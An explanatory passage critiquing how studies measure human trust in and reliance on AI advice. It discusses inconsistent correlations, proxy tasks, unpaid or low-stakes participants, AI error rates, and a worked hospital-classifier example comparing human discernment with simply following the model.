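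Warren and colleagues report that, across all 208 participants, people who said they trusted the AI more also followed it more (correlation 0.425). But the published correlation within each of the three groups is negative (−0.35, −0.17 and −0.35). These figures could all be correct only if the groups differed greatly in their average trust and reliance, and they did not. At least one set of figures is probably wrong, so the study is poor evidence about whether questionnaires predict reliance.

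Weight of advice, a behavioural measure, shows how far people moved their estimates towards a model's, but not whether they should have. Someone who adopts every estimate the model gives, good or bad, gets a full score of 1.

Some experiments have people use an explanation to predict what an AI will decide, which is easier than making a decision with the AI's help. In 2020 Zana Buçinca and colleagues compared this common proxy task with a decision task and found that results on the proxy did not predict results on the decision task. People's ratings of trust and preference did not predict how well they performed either. People have to study the explanation to guess the AI's answer, but they can ignore it when making a decision. In the apartment experiments, too, the people who were best at predicting the model were no better at using it.

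Many participants also risk nothing. Warren's fact-checkers received £4.50 whatever they decided, and those who chose "do more research" didn't have to do any. Without risk, such choices may not count as trust by Jacovi and colleagues' definition. Yin and colleagues paid some people 10 cents for each correct prediction, up to $4 in total, and found no significant effect. This suggests small bonuses don't change much, but it doesn't show how a doctor would behave when a mistake could kill a patient.

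How often the AI is wrong in an experiment also matters. Palod and Warren both made the AI wrong half the time, which gives researchers plenty of errors to study. The hospital's classifier is right about 94% of patients, so a doctor would see a wrong label only about once in 17 cases and might stop looking for errors.

People also need more discernment to improve on a classifier when it is highly accurate. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) proposes comparing people's results with a baseline, the better of always following the AI and always following the human. Suppose the hospital's doctors accepted 73% of right labels and 36% of wrong ones, like Warren's fact-checkers, and chose the opposite label whenever they rejected one. Their discernment would be 37 points, but they would be right about only 72% of patients, compared with 94% if they followed every label.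 Per 1,000 patients, they would catch 38 of the classifier's 60 errors but reject about 254 correct labels.
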